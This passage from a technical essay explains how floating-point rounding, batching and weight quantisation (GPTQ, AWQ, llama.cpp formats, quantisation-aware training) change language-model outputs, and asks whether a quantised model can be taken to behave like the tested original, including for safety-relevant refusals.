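The remaining differences come mostly from rounding during arithmetic. Computers store fractions and very large numbers in floating point, as a limited number of significant binary digits and a power of two. Single precision (32 bits) keeps 24 of these digits, and double precision keeps 53.

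*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1. In single precision, the computer gets 0. It rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ because the sum needs 25 binary digits, one more than single precision holds, and then subtracts 2²⁴. Double precision has room for the extra digit and gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since single precision gives 1 if the computer subtracts 2²⁴ before adding 1.

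A language model's scores come from many long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) speeds these up by splitting each sum among parallel workers and adding their partial results. This can change the answer because of rounding. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ is exactly 2, but in single precision a single worker adding from left to right rounds away both ones and gets 0. If two workers take two numbers each, one gets 2²⁴ and the other gets 1 − 2²⁴, which single precision can store exactly, so the total is 1. Both methods are reasonable, and in a real model their results usually differ only in the last digit or so.

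Providers process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU routines split their sums differently depending on the size of the input. The numbers for the same request may therefore be added in a different order at busy and quiet times. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists further causes, including the block size a routine works in, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs that share the model.

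### From the last digit to a different word

Greedy decoding hides these discrepancies only when the decision margin, the preferred token's lead over the runner-up, is large enough. When the top two scores are close, a difference in the last bit can change which token comes first, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies of the same models run on the same GPU in BF16 and in FP16. Depending on the model and the test, between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts produced different text. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, gave different replies in the two formats to 59 of 100 maths problems. In 30 of those 59 cases, the two leading tokens had exactly the same score in BF16 at the point where the replies first differed. When the replies stayed identical, the median gap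 between the top two scores at a comparable point was about 5.9. Rounding typically changed a score by about 0.026, which is more than enough to break a tie but negligible against a lead of 5.9.

Once one token differs, the replies tend to diverge, but they may still be equivalent. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote code, only 26 per cent of its programs were identical in the two formats, but 98 per cent had the same test results. In maths, however, 19 per cent of the model's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

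More precise arithmetic removes most of the variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found almost no variation with 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower and takes more memory. To reduce the extra computation, Du and colleagues instead repeated only the last step of the calculation in 32 bits, and only when the margin was very small. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical replies by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4 per cent to the running time. The benefit disappeared when the GPU handled eight or more requests at once, as a busy service normally would.

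To test how often changing the batch size turns a refusal into an answer, Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent the same prompts to three small models in batches of different sizes. Automatic scoring found flips, which are test items on which two versions are judged differently, on 0.51 per cent of the safety items. Kadadekar then read 63 of the suspected flips and judged only 17 to be genuine. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16 per cent, or less than one request in 500.

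Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspected flips on a newer GPU, and 22 of them recurred with the standard vLLM software. None recurred with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which is good evidence that the order of addition caused those 22.

A larger comparison of 15 models found flip rates from zero to 2.4 per cent, but it relied on automatic scoring, which had greatly overcounted flips in the smaller test. Flips from compliance to refusal outnumbered flips the other way by 159 to 81, so the two would partly cancel out in an overall refusal rate. These results come from small models with greedy decoding, and one person did the manual review. Still, they suggest that changes in the order of addition affect a safety result much less than a wrong template or an unsuitable default can.

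### Proofs about the network on paper

Small differences matter more when someone claims to have proved that a network never does a certain thing. Programs called verifiers attempt such proofs for fairly small networks. A typical proof would show that an image classifier gives the same label to every image within some small distance of a given one.

Szász and colleagues distinguish two objects that such a proof might be about. The theoretical network *f*(*x*; θ) is a mathematical function of the input *x* and the weights θ, evaluated in exact arithmetic. The deployed network *r*(*x*; θ, *E*) is what a machine computes in an environment *E*, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. If that order can vary between runs, *r* is the set of all outputs with nonzero probability.

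A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it reports as proven holds for *f*, and practically sound if every such property holds for every possible output of *r*. Szász and colleagues show that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. They round these bounds outwards when necessary, so the exact result always lies between them. The result that a real machine calculates may still lie outside them, as the earlier sum shows. Suppose a network's output is 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ and the claim is that the output is at least 1. A verifier that calculates (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + (1 + 1) never has to round, so both of its bounds are exactly 2. It correctly proves the claim for the theoretical network, but a machine that adds from left to right in single precision outputs 0.

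A higher-precision proof would not help, because it would describe *f* more accurately but the machine would still output 0. Interval arithmetic works if the environment is deterministic and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the machine. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find one that gives the most extreme output, and Szász and colleagues suspect there is no efficient way to do this. They also built networks that misbehaved only in particular environments, and none of the verifiers they tested caught all of them.

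The gap between the theoretical network and the deployed one differs from an ordinary compiler bug. A floating-point source program can specify the order of its additions, and a compiler that preserves its semantics must produce the same result. The theoretical network has no set order of additions and no rounding, so hardly any machine reproduces it exactly. A safety evaluation of a language model avoids this problem because it tests a deployed network, though only in the environment the evaluators used.

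### The compiler fault that affected Claude

In 2025 a compiler bug changed the output of a widely used model. Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, which are processors designed for machine learning. On 25 August its engineers deployed new code for choosing tokens, which triggered a dormant bug in XLA, the compiler that prepares models for TPUs. Anthropic described the bug the next month in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

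Claude's token probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the compiler could run some steps in 32 bits, which suits the chip better. Because of this mismatch, two steps that should have agreed on the most likely token could disagree, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it with the August code, which was meant to fix the cause. The workaround had been masking a second fault in a fast approximate routine for finding the highest-scoring tokens, which returned the wrong tokens for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

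Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. On Haiku it lasted ten days according to Anthropic's dates (25 August to 4 September), although InfoQ (2025) reports almost two weeks. Engineers withdrew the new code from Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints fitted the same bug. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution. For a lasting repair, they replaced the approximate routine with an exact one that works at higher precision, and worked with Google's compiler team on the underlying bug.

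Two other faults overlapped with this one. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The symptoms varied by platform, which made the causes hard to separate. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load.

This closely resembles the situation Torvalds complained about with `memcpy`, where the code that runs depends on the processor. The weights were the same on all three kinds of hardware, but customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms did not encounter the compiler fault. An evaluation run on one of those platforms during the same two weeks would not have detected it.

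### One model, many providers

Anyone may offer an open-weight model as a paid service, and dozens of companies do. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared such services in late 2025. Providers of the same model tended to charge similar prices but differed in speed, the length of text they accepted and how they reported errors. The paper did not compare the quality of their answers.

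Moonshot looked at quality after users reported odd test scores for its models. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the anomalies came from wrong sampling settings, and differences between its own service and those of other providers were widespread. The company now publishes six checks for providers, none of which measures refusals. They cover sampling settings, reading text in images, reasoning about images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming.

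Companies can also serve the same model differently without doing anything improper, which makes cheating hard to detect. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. The test measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, and it has to allow for honest differences to avoid false accusations. The paper covers 37 services, most offering Qwen3.8-27B and the rest Gemma-4-31B. Some used 4-bit weights, some ignored the temperature that the customer had asked for, and some added standing instructions of their own. Even the service run by one model's developer penalised repeated words.

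The test raised few false alarms for the 26 services without such peculiarities. But it flagged one service, which openly added its own instructions, in 79 per cent of trials with short replies and 99 per cent with longer ones. The three Qwen services with 4-bit weights almost never triggered it. Mei and colleagues had calibrated the test to tolerate rounded weights, so this doesn't mean that the rounding had no effect.

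*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared the accuracy of 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, ranged from 41.5 to 51.0 per cent, a gap of about three questions. Programming scores ranged from 80.5 to 86.2 per cent.

Most of the gap was between the thirteen services that ran the model in BF16 and the six that used an 8-bit format, often under a name such as "Turbo". The 8-bit services scored on average 9 points lower on the competition and 5.5 points lower on another set of maths problems, but a quick test of general knowledge showed no difference. These providers had rounded the model's weights to make it cheaper to run, so their customers were no longer getting quite the same weights.

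## Why quantised weights are not compiled code

Adding the same numbers in a different order usually changes a model's scores only in the last digit or so. Quantisation changes them much more, because it replaces nearly every weight with a slightly different number before the arithmetic begins. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, is easy to work through by hand.

### Sixteen levels for each group

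Quantisation software splits the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. With *b* bits per weight it can distinguish 2ᵇ levels. It spaces these evenly from the smallest weight in the group, *m*, to the largest, *M*, so the step between neighbouring levels is

Δ = (*M* − *m*) / (2ᵇ − 1)

The file stores each weight *w* as a whole number *q*, and the inference engine later turns *q* back into an approximate weight *ŵ*:

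*q* = round((*w* − *m*) / Δ)

*ŵ* = *m* + Δ*q*

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes one such format, Q4_1, which stores one step and one minimum for every 32 weights. Q4_1 is part of llama.cpp, an engine that many people use to run models on their own computers.

If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, four bits give 16 levels that are 0.75 / 15 = 0.05 apart. Three of the weights might round as follows:

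| Original weight | (*w* − *m*) / Δ | Stored number | Quantised weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 8.4 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.08 | 4.4 | 4 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.33 | 12.6 | 13 | 0.35 | +0.02 |

A very small model could multiply these weights by three inputs and add up the results. The total is its score for refusing minus its score for complying, so it refuses when the total is positive. For the inputs (1, 1, −0.1), the original weights give 0.12 − 0.08 − 0.033 = 0.007, and the model refuses. The quantised weights give 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.035 = −0.035, and it complies. For the inputs (1, 0, 1), both sets of weights give 0.45, so the model refuses in both cases.

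The score changes by the sum of each rounding error times its input. With the inputs (1, 1, −0.1), the errors add up to −0.042, which reverses a lead of 0.007. With (1, 0, 1), they cancel out. That refusal would have held even if they had not, because each error is at most half a step, or 0.025, so the score could have moved by at most 0.05. A real model adds up thousands of products in each sum and passes the results through dozens of layers, so a worst-case limit calculated this way soon becomes too large to be useful.

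Kurt's rule of thumb for the typical error is that if errors are spread evenly across a step of size Δ, their variance is Δ²/12. An extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter. Smaller groups also help, because one unusually large weight increases the step size for its whole group. If the largest weight in the example were 1.20 instead of 0.45, the step would double to 0.10.

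### Choosing values with sample text

Round-to-nearest minimises the error in each weight separately, but the next layer receives sums of weights times inputs. Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, reduce the error in those sums by first running sample text, known as calibration data, through the original model.

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, quantise one layer at a time. If *W* stands for a layer's weights and *X* for the inputs that the layer receives from the calibration data, they look for quantised weights *Ŵ* that make

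‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖²

as small as possible. This is the squared difference between the layer's old outputs and its new ones. The algorithm rounds some of the weights, then adjusts those it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. It took about four hours on one GPU to quantise a model with 175 billion weights.

In the small example, suppose the first two inputs are always equal in the calibration data, while the third varies around zero independently of them. Rounding 0.12 to 0.10 loses 0.02, so GPTQ adds about 0.02 to the second weight. That weight goes from −0.08 to −0.06 and rounds to −0.05 instead of −0.10. For the inputs (1, 1, −0.1), the score becomes 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.035 = 0.015, and the model refuses again. But for the inputs (0, 1, 0), which never occurred in the calibration data, the error grows from 0.02 to 0.03.

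*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) argues that GPTQ may fit the calibration data too closely. Its own method uses the data only to measure the average size of each input. The paper found that a small share of the weights matters far more than the rest. Rounding OPT-6.7B, an older open-weight model, to 3 bits raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1 per cent of the weights at 16 bits brought it down to 11.39 when those were the weights that multiply the largest inputs. Keeping the largest weights instead hardly helped.

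Hardware handles a mixture of 3-bit and 16-bit numbers poorly, so AWQ multiplies the important weights by some factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. Doubling 0.12 gives 0.24, which rounds to 0.25. Because the input is halved, this acts like a weight of 0.125, and the error falls from 0.02 to 0.005. In the example, the score for (1, 1, −0.1) rises only to −0.01, so the model still complies. A larger factor can make things worse by rounding the other weights in the group more coarsely. On OPT-6.7B, doubling the important weights gave a perplexity of 11.92, and multiplying them by four gave a worse 12.36.

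Compilers sometimes use sample data too. In profile-guided optimisation, a compiler records which parts of a program run most often and focuses on speeding those up. A bad sample may leave the program slow, but its output is still correct for every input. With GPTQ or AWQ, a bad sample makes the output itself less accurate. Lin and colleagues sensibly take their sample from general training text to avoid favouring any particular task, but neither method gives any special weight to refusals.

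Quantisation also harms a model's performance much more on some prompts than on others. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on passages of web text. The average correlation between the errors of the two methods in a pair was 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. If one method handles a passage badly, others probably will too, so switching methods may not help.

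### What the name of a format covers

llama.cpp's volunteers developed its formats through code contributions and online discussion, and Kurt notes that formal descriptions are lacking. A name such as Q4_K_M looks like a number of bits, but it refers to a recipe that treats different parts of the model differently.

The recipe is in llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*. Most arrays of weights get 4 bits. In about half the layers, the arrays that compute the attention mechanism's "values" and those that produce the feed-forward block's output get 6 bits. Attention combines information from different tokens, while the feed-forward block processes each token separately. In a model with 32 layers, the layers with extra bits are the first four, the last four and every third one in between. The array that produces the final token scores also gets 6 bits. The code leaves some small but sensitive arrays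 unquantised.

For Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, this averages 4.89 bits per weight, according to *quantize*, the guide to llama.cpp's conversion tool. The file shrinks from 14.96 gibibytes to 4.58. Q2_K averages 3.16 bits per weight, despite the 2 in its name. People accept the extra size because a suitable mixture gives a much lower error for slightly more bits, according to the documentation for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

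Two files with the same format name can contain different weights. In llama.cpp, users can turn off the mixture of formats, or supply an "importance matrix", which records how strongly each part of the model responds to a text they choose. With the older Q4_0 format, supplying this matrix also moves some early arrays to a different format. According to a comment in the code, this guards against "craziness" in those arrays. An evaluator who records only "Q4_K_M" therefore hasn't fully identified the version.

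### Training with the rounding included

GPTQ and AWQ quantise a model after it has been trained. Quantisation-aware training applies rounding during training, so that the resulting weights work well once rounded.

*A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The training software keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, called the master weights. At each step it rounds them, runs the model with the rounded values, measures the prediction error and corrects the master weights. If it kept only the rounded weights, small corrections would be lost. For example, if weights are rounded to the nearest 0.05, a weight of 0.10 that needed to rise by 0.001 would round back to 0.10. A master weight can rise a little at each step until it passes 0.125, when the rounded weight changes to 0.15.

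Training depends on knowing how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, but a tiny change in a master weight usually doesn't change its rounded value. The common solution, the straight-through estimator, calculates the correction as if the rounding step had passed the number through unchanged. Song and colleagues call this a coarse approximation. At very low precision, some weights can keep jumping back and forth between two levels. Even so, the method often recovers much of the accuracy that rounding after training would lose.

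In June 2026, Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* announced versions of its open-weight Gemma 4 made using quantisation-aware training (QAT). Some are for the Q4_0 format and others for a mobile format that stores certain parts in 2 bits. Google says they are better overall than models quantised after training, but the announcement reports no safety tests.

Such training produces a different model, not a rounded copy of the old one. How closely it follows the original depends on the training recipe. *SiLQ* (2025) trains the quantised model to imitate the original's predictions. A recipe that trains only on text does not use those predictions as a target. Toeda (2026), in *Gemma 4 QAT Q4_0 vs PTQ Q4_K_M on an RTX 5070 Ti*, found that only 23 to 32 per cent of replies were identical between Google's 4-bit models and ordinary 4-bit ones, although each model always repeated its own replies exactly.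 The formats also differed, so the training may not account for all of the mismatch.

### Weak signals and broken layers

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026, ACL) argue in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that 4-bit and 2-bit models fail in different ways. They quantised Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ and had it complete sentences stating simple facts, such as the capital of a country.

Zhou and colleagues call the usual failure at 4 bits signal degradation. The correct answer was no longer ranked first, but it usually stayed among the model's top five candidates. The layers still worked much as they had in the original. Replacing certain internal values with those from the 16-bit model made the correct answer markedly more likely.

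The failure at 2 bits is computation collapse. The correct answer fell thousands of places in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model tended to produce common words such as "the" instead. Replacing the same internal values no longer helped, because the later layers could not process even correct values. The table shows the model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the GSM8K maths problems.

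| Bits per weight | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.4 | 56.8 |
| 4 | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 24.2 | 1.0 |

MMLU questions have four options, so 24.2 per cent is no better than guessing. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) points out that small changes in the total score, such as those at 4 bits, can hide many changed answers.

Zhou and colleagues partly repaired the 4-bit model without retraining it. They kept the first two layers at 8 bits and amplified the signal from the layer with the most confident prediction. They tested the repair on the 2,116 facts that the 16-bit model got right and the 4-bit model got wrong, and the repaired model got 75 per cent of them right. Almost any change would have brought some improvement, because the 4-bit model had got all of these facts wrong. A model quantised with AWQ instead of GPTQ, for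 example, got 28 per cent right. The repaired model did much better than that, so the repair does seem to have worked. Similar repairs failed at 2 bits, where Zhou and colleagues think only something like retraining would help.

They also say that the two failures are not strictly tied to the number of bits, and Kurt's results support this. In the smallest 3-bit format Kurt tested, the chat version of the same Llama model solved 68.3 per cent of the GSM8K problems, against 77.6 per cent at 16 bits. The 3-bit GPTQ model had fallen to 10.2 per cent. The two models are not quite the same, and the llama.cpp format really averages 3.64 bits, but the difference is still very large for two files that people would both call 3-bit.

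Collapse is a smaller worry for safety evaluation than degradation, because anyone who tries a collapsed model will notice. A degraded model still sounds competent, but it could stop refusing requests that the original model was only slightly more likely to refuse than to answer, just as it can lose facts the original barely knew. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments mostly tested factual recall and did not measure refusals.

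### What would count as the source?

People sometimes compare a model's weights to a binary, since both are large files that a machine can run and a person can't read. The comparison works only if something corresponds to the source code.

The GNU General Public License, one of the main free-software licences, defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, used the same idea in its definition of open-source AI. To qualify, developers must release the weights, the code and a detailed description of the training data, but not necessarily the data. Critics objected that nobody can rebuild or fully study a model without its data. Supporters replied that developers often can't legally publish the data, and that most people who modify a model start from its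 weights.

If the training data and code are the source, training is the compilation, and a correct compilation would produce weights that do only what the data and code allow. But the data and code don't determine how the model should answer a new request. Two training runs that start from different random values may produce models with different refusal rates, and neither is an incorrect compilation. The 16-bit weights would also already be the compiled program, so quantising them would be like editing that program after the tests, which most engineers would take as a reason to test it again.

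The original weights are a more useful candidate because the evaluators tested them. They also meet the licence's definition better than a 4-bit file does. llama.cpp warns that quantising an already quantised file can severely reduce its quality. Google published unquantised weights alongside its 4-bit models for people who need other formats.

Semantic preservation would then mean that the quantised model produces only text the original could have produced. With greedy decoding, this is too strict because every reply would have to match word for word, and even switching between two 16-bit formats changed about half or more of the replies in Du and colleagues' tests. If the model samples its words, the condition is far too weak, because a version that never refused would pass if the original could occasionally have given the same answers.

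The proof that every trace property carries over requires one set of traces to lie entirely inside the other. We could reasonably ask instead for the probabilities to stay close, but that wouldn't guarantee that the proof's requirement is met.

The remaining candidate is a written specification of behaviour, such as the documents several developers publish about how their models should act. If such a document is the source, a quantised model that refused a dangerous request the original had answered would be the more correct of the two. This fits what users care about, which is safety rather than resemblance to another model. However, the documents are in ordinary language, and deciding what counts as harmful takes judgement. No one has proved that any original model follows its document in every case, so there is no established property to preserve. Evaluators would therefore have to evaluate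 each version against the document.

Programmers edit C source code, which also states what the program should do. People edit a language model's weights, but what the model should do is written down elsewhere, if at all.

### How much of the comparison survives

The lack of an exact specification seems the most serious difference. When `memcpy` changed, people could open the C standard and argue about who had broken the rules, but no comparable rule forbids rounding a weight from 0.12 to 0.10. The original weights could be treated as an exact specification, and GPTQ does use them as its target. But GPTQ only measures how far a layer's output has moved, so it treats a change that loses a refusal the same as an equally large change that gains one.

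Quantisation is also deliberately lossy. A 16-bit weight can take tens of thousands of values, but a 4-bit weight can take only 16 within its group. This alone doesn't rule out the comparison, because some compiler options also trade accuracy for speed. GCC's `-ffast-math` lets the compiler rearrange floating-point arithmetic in ways the source doesn't allow, so a program that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision may return 1, whereas following the source exactly gives 0.

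This is a fair reply, but it doesn't justify skipping a retest. Programmers who turn on `-ffast-math` give up the guarantee that made it safe to rely on the source, and if the numbers matter, they test the program with the option on. Quantisation errors are also much larger. Rounding a weight from 0.12 to 0.10 changes it by 17 per cent, and few programmers would use a compiler that changed the constants in their code by that much.

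A model's behaviour also depends on all its weights together, whereas programmers can often trace a property of a program to a few functions and inspect the machine code for those. This contrast is easy to overstate, because some weights clearly matter more than others. Lin and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by protecting 1 per cent of the weights, and Zhou and colleagues found that much of the 4-bit damage to Llama began in the first few layers, although in Qwen and Gemma it built up evenly. But these results concern predicting text and recalling facts. Protecting refusals in the same way would require finding the weights that matter most for refusing and showing that errors from the rest of the network don't undo the benefit.

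Finally, some models have no high-precision original to compare with. Song and colleagues describe models whose weights can take only three values during training, or about 1.58 bits each. *QATFactory* (2026) cites recent work on training models in 4-bit formats from the start. The training software may still keep high-precision master weights, but running the model on those without rounding would give a version no one intended to use. If the developer evaluates the low-precision model and releases the same file, quantisation creates no difference between the tested model and the one users get, unless someone later converts the file to another format.

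## What it means for two versions to behave the same

Someone who says that a 4-bit model behaves like its 16-bit original could mean any of these things:

- Same text: both versions give word-for-word the same reply to every prompt.
- Same decisions: the wording may differ, but a judge reaches the same verdict on both replies to each prompt, for example that both are refusals.
- Same rate: both versions refuse equally often over the whole set of prompts, though perhaps not on the same ones.

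Two versions that produce the same text also make the same decisions, and versions that make the same decisions have the same rate. The reverse isn't true. In the tests by Du and colleagues, most of the programs that Qwen2.5-3B wrote differed between two 16-bit formats, but nearly all had the same test results. If one version refused the odd-numbered prompts and the other refused the even-numbered ones, both would have a refusal rate of 50 per cent, but their decisions would differ on every prompt.

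Comparing two versions assumes that both are scored by the same rule. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored one model's replies to the GSM8K maths problems with two rules for finding the final answer in the text. The same replies scored 23.2 per cent with one rule and 56.6 per cent with the other.

### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose that two versions each answer 60 per cent of a test correctly. Rababah and colleagues show that the share of questions both get right can lie anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, the overlap can't exceed 60, because neither version has more than 60 right answers. Together they have 120 right answers to 100 questions, so at least 20 questions must have two. In general, if the versions score *a* and *b* as fractions of 1,

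max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ share both get right ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

The range is much narrower when both scores are high. If two versions each refuse 480 of 500 harmful requests, they must have at least 460 refusals in common. The modified version answers 20 requests, and the original may have refused anywhere from none to all of those 20.

Rababah and colleagues then measured the overlap for four models, which they quantised with llama.cpp. The table gives the percentage of questions that the original and the quantised version both got right on ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science.

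| Format | Llama 3.2 3B | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 57.3 | 51.0 | 67.8 | 62.0 |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 56.9 | 51.1 | 68.2 | 62.4 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K) | 57.3 | 50.2 | 68.0 | 61.9 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K) | 55.2 | 50.9 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 50.2 | 47.5 | 65.3 | 59.3 |

The overlap hardly changes between 8 bits and 4, but falls for every model at 2. On Winogrande, a test of which of two nouns a sentence refers to, the original Vicuna and its 6-bit copy each scored 52 per cent, but both were right on only 29.4 per cent of the questions. If two models with that score answered independently, both would be right on 27 per cent. However, a model that scores 52 per cent on two-option questions is mostly guessing, so it has few firm answers for a copy to reproduce.

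These figures probably overstate the effect of rounding. Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.1 per cent on ARC at 16 bits and 64.2 at 8 bits, then lost little more down to 2 bits. Vicuna's score rose by ten points at 8 bits. Rounding to 8 bits seldom changes scores this much, so Rababah and colleagues may well have run or scored the originals differently from the rounded versions. They also treat an overlap of 68.2 per cent as a flip rate of 31.8 per cent, which counts questions that both versions got wrong as flips. Their own scores for that case imply a flip rate of 15.4 per cent.

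Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, controlled for the software when they tested two models from Cloudflare that choose one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. On the same engine, rounding to 8 bits changed between 0.9 and 2.1 per cent of 2,400 choices, and rounding to 4 bits changed between 3.5 and 5.8 per cent. Restarting the engine, switching engines or changing the batch size never changed more than 0.92 per cent of choices. After one restart, 6.3 per cent of the smaller model's outputs were no longer identical to the last bit, but all 2,400 choices stayed the same.

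They also ran a 4-bit copy of the larger model on all 31,275 of their questions. The copy got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 430 right that the original had got wrong, so its score was only six questions lower. Such changes in answers are common. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and in the median case the two models disagreed on 12 per cent of the items. In 145 of the comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models had got different questions right.

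### Decision margins

Flips usually happen where the decision margin is small, as in the rounding example with three weights. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which proposed counting flips in compressed language models, found that answers were more likely to change when the best and second-best options had similar probabilities. Correct answers also had larger margins on average than wrong ones, which helps explain why a total score can stay steady while many wrong answers change.

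If *m* is the original's decision margin, the modified version's margin is *m* plus some error. The simplest assumption is that the error follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, which serves here as the unit of noise. The decision flips if the error is large enough to carry the margin past zero, so

probability of a flip = Φ(−|*m*| / σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An exact tie flips half the time. A margin of one noise unit flips 16 per cent of the time, two units 2.3 per cent, and three units about 0.1 per cent.

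Quantisation can change about half of a model's choices between nearly tied options. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) studied two models that fill in many words of a text at once. After quantisation to 4 bits, 47 per cent of the choices with a margin below 0.1 changed in one model and 51 per cent in the other.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tests the formula on reward models. A reward model scores replies, and developers use the scores to train other models or to pick the best of several replies. The main test has 2,985 pairs of replies, and in each pair one reply is known to be better. The margin is the difference between the two scores, and a flip means that quantisation changes which reply the model prefers.

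Across 30 combinations of a model and a 4-bit method, 88.9 to 100 per cent of the flips occurred within two noise units of a tie. Small models flipped more often because more of their decisions were close. In one family of models, all quantised to the same 4-bit format, 24.9 per cent of comparisons were within two noise units of a tie for a model with 0.6 billion weights, compared with 7.0 per cent for one with 8 billion.

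The formula was less good at predicting the number of flips. It overestimated the number in all 30 cases, usually by 20 to 45 per cent. It also failed for some ordinary language models that Shewale and colleagues asked to judge pairs of replies. In the worst case, it predicted flips on 23.6 per cent of pairs, but 37.6 per cent flipped. So a small margin is a good sign that a decision is fragile, but the bell curve gives only a rough estimate of the total number of flips.

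Two versions can be the same in one of the three senses and differ in another, as happened with one of the reward models, based on Llama 3.2 1B. Quantisation turned 60 right decisions wrong and 59 wrong ones right, so the score fell only from 88.41 to 88.38 per cent. Shewale and colleagues then had each version choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems. The two versions chose different solutions for 50.3 per cent of the problems (partly because of tied scores), but the final answer differed for only 4.5 per cent.

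### Whether flips cancel out

The rate stays the same if equal numbers of flips occur in each direction, which there is some reason to expect. For *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) made 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models and compared their choices of the next token. When the top two tokens had close scores, the alterations narrowed the gap about as often as they widened it.

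But errors without a preferred direction cancel out only if about as many close decisions fall on each side. In the reward models, the original had got 68 to 84 per cent of the comparisons within two noise units right, so it had more right decisions to lose than wrong ones to repair. The wrong ones flipped more readily, which partly offset this imbalance. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request may be in a similar position, with many refusals to lose and few to gain. Unbiased rounding errors could then lower its refusal rate, unless most of its refusals have wide margins. *QuantiBias* (2026) argues that they do for openly harmful requests.

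Margins also depend on how familiar the prompts are. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) studied a small model that chooses among named options. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3 per cent of its decisions on items like those it was trained on, and 21.4 per cent on questions from public tests. The median margin was 5.7 on the familiar items and 0.7 on the public questions. This is an extreme case, because the model answered only 37 per cent of the public questions correctly. Still, a safety test full of blatant, familiar requests could easily produce fewer flips than the odder requests real users send.

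The original's mistakes give some indication of where flips will occur. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) examined quantised agents, which are models that act by calling other programs. Their additional mistakes were mostly ones the original already made occasionally, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. This fits the margin account, since a flip usually promotes the runner-up, which the original would have chosen under slightly different conditions.

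There is a competing account in which rounding changes margins systematically as well as adding noise:

new margin = *c* × old margin + *b* + noise

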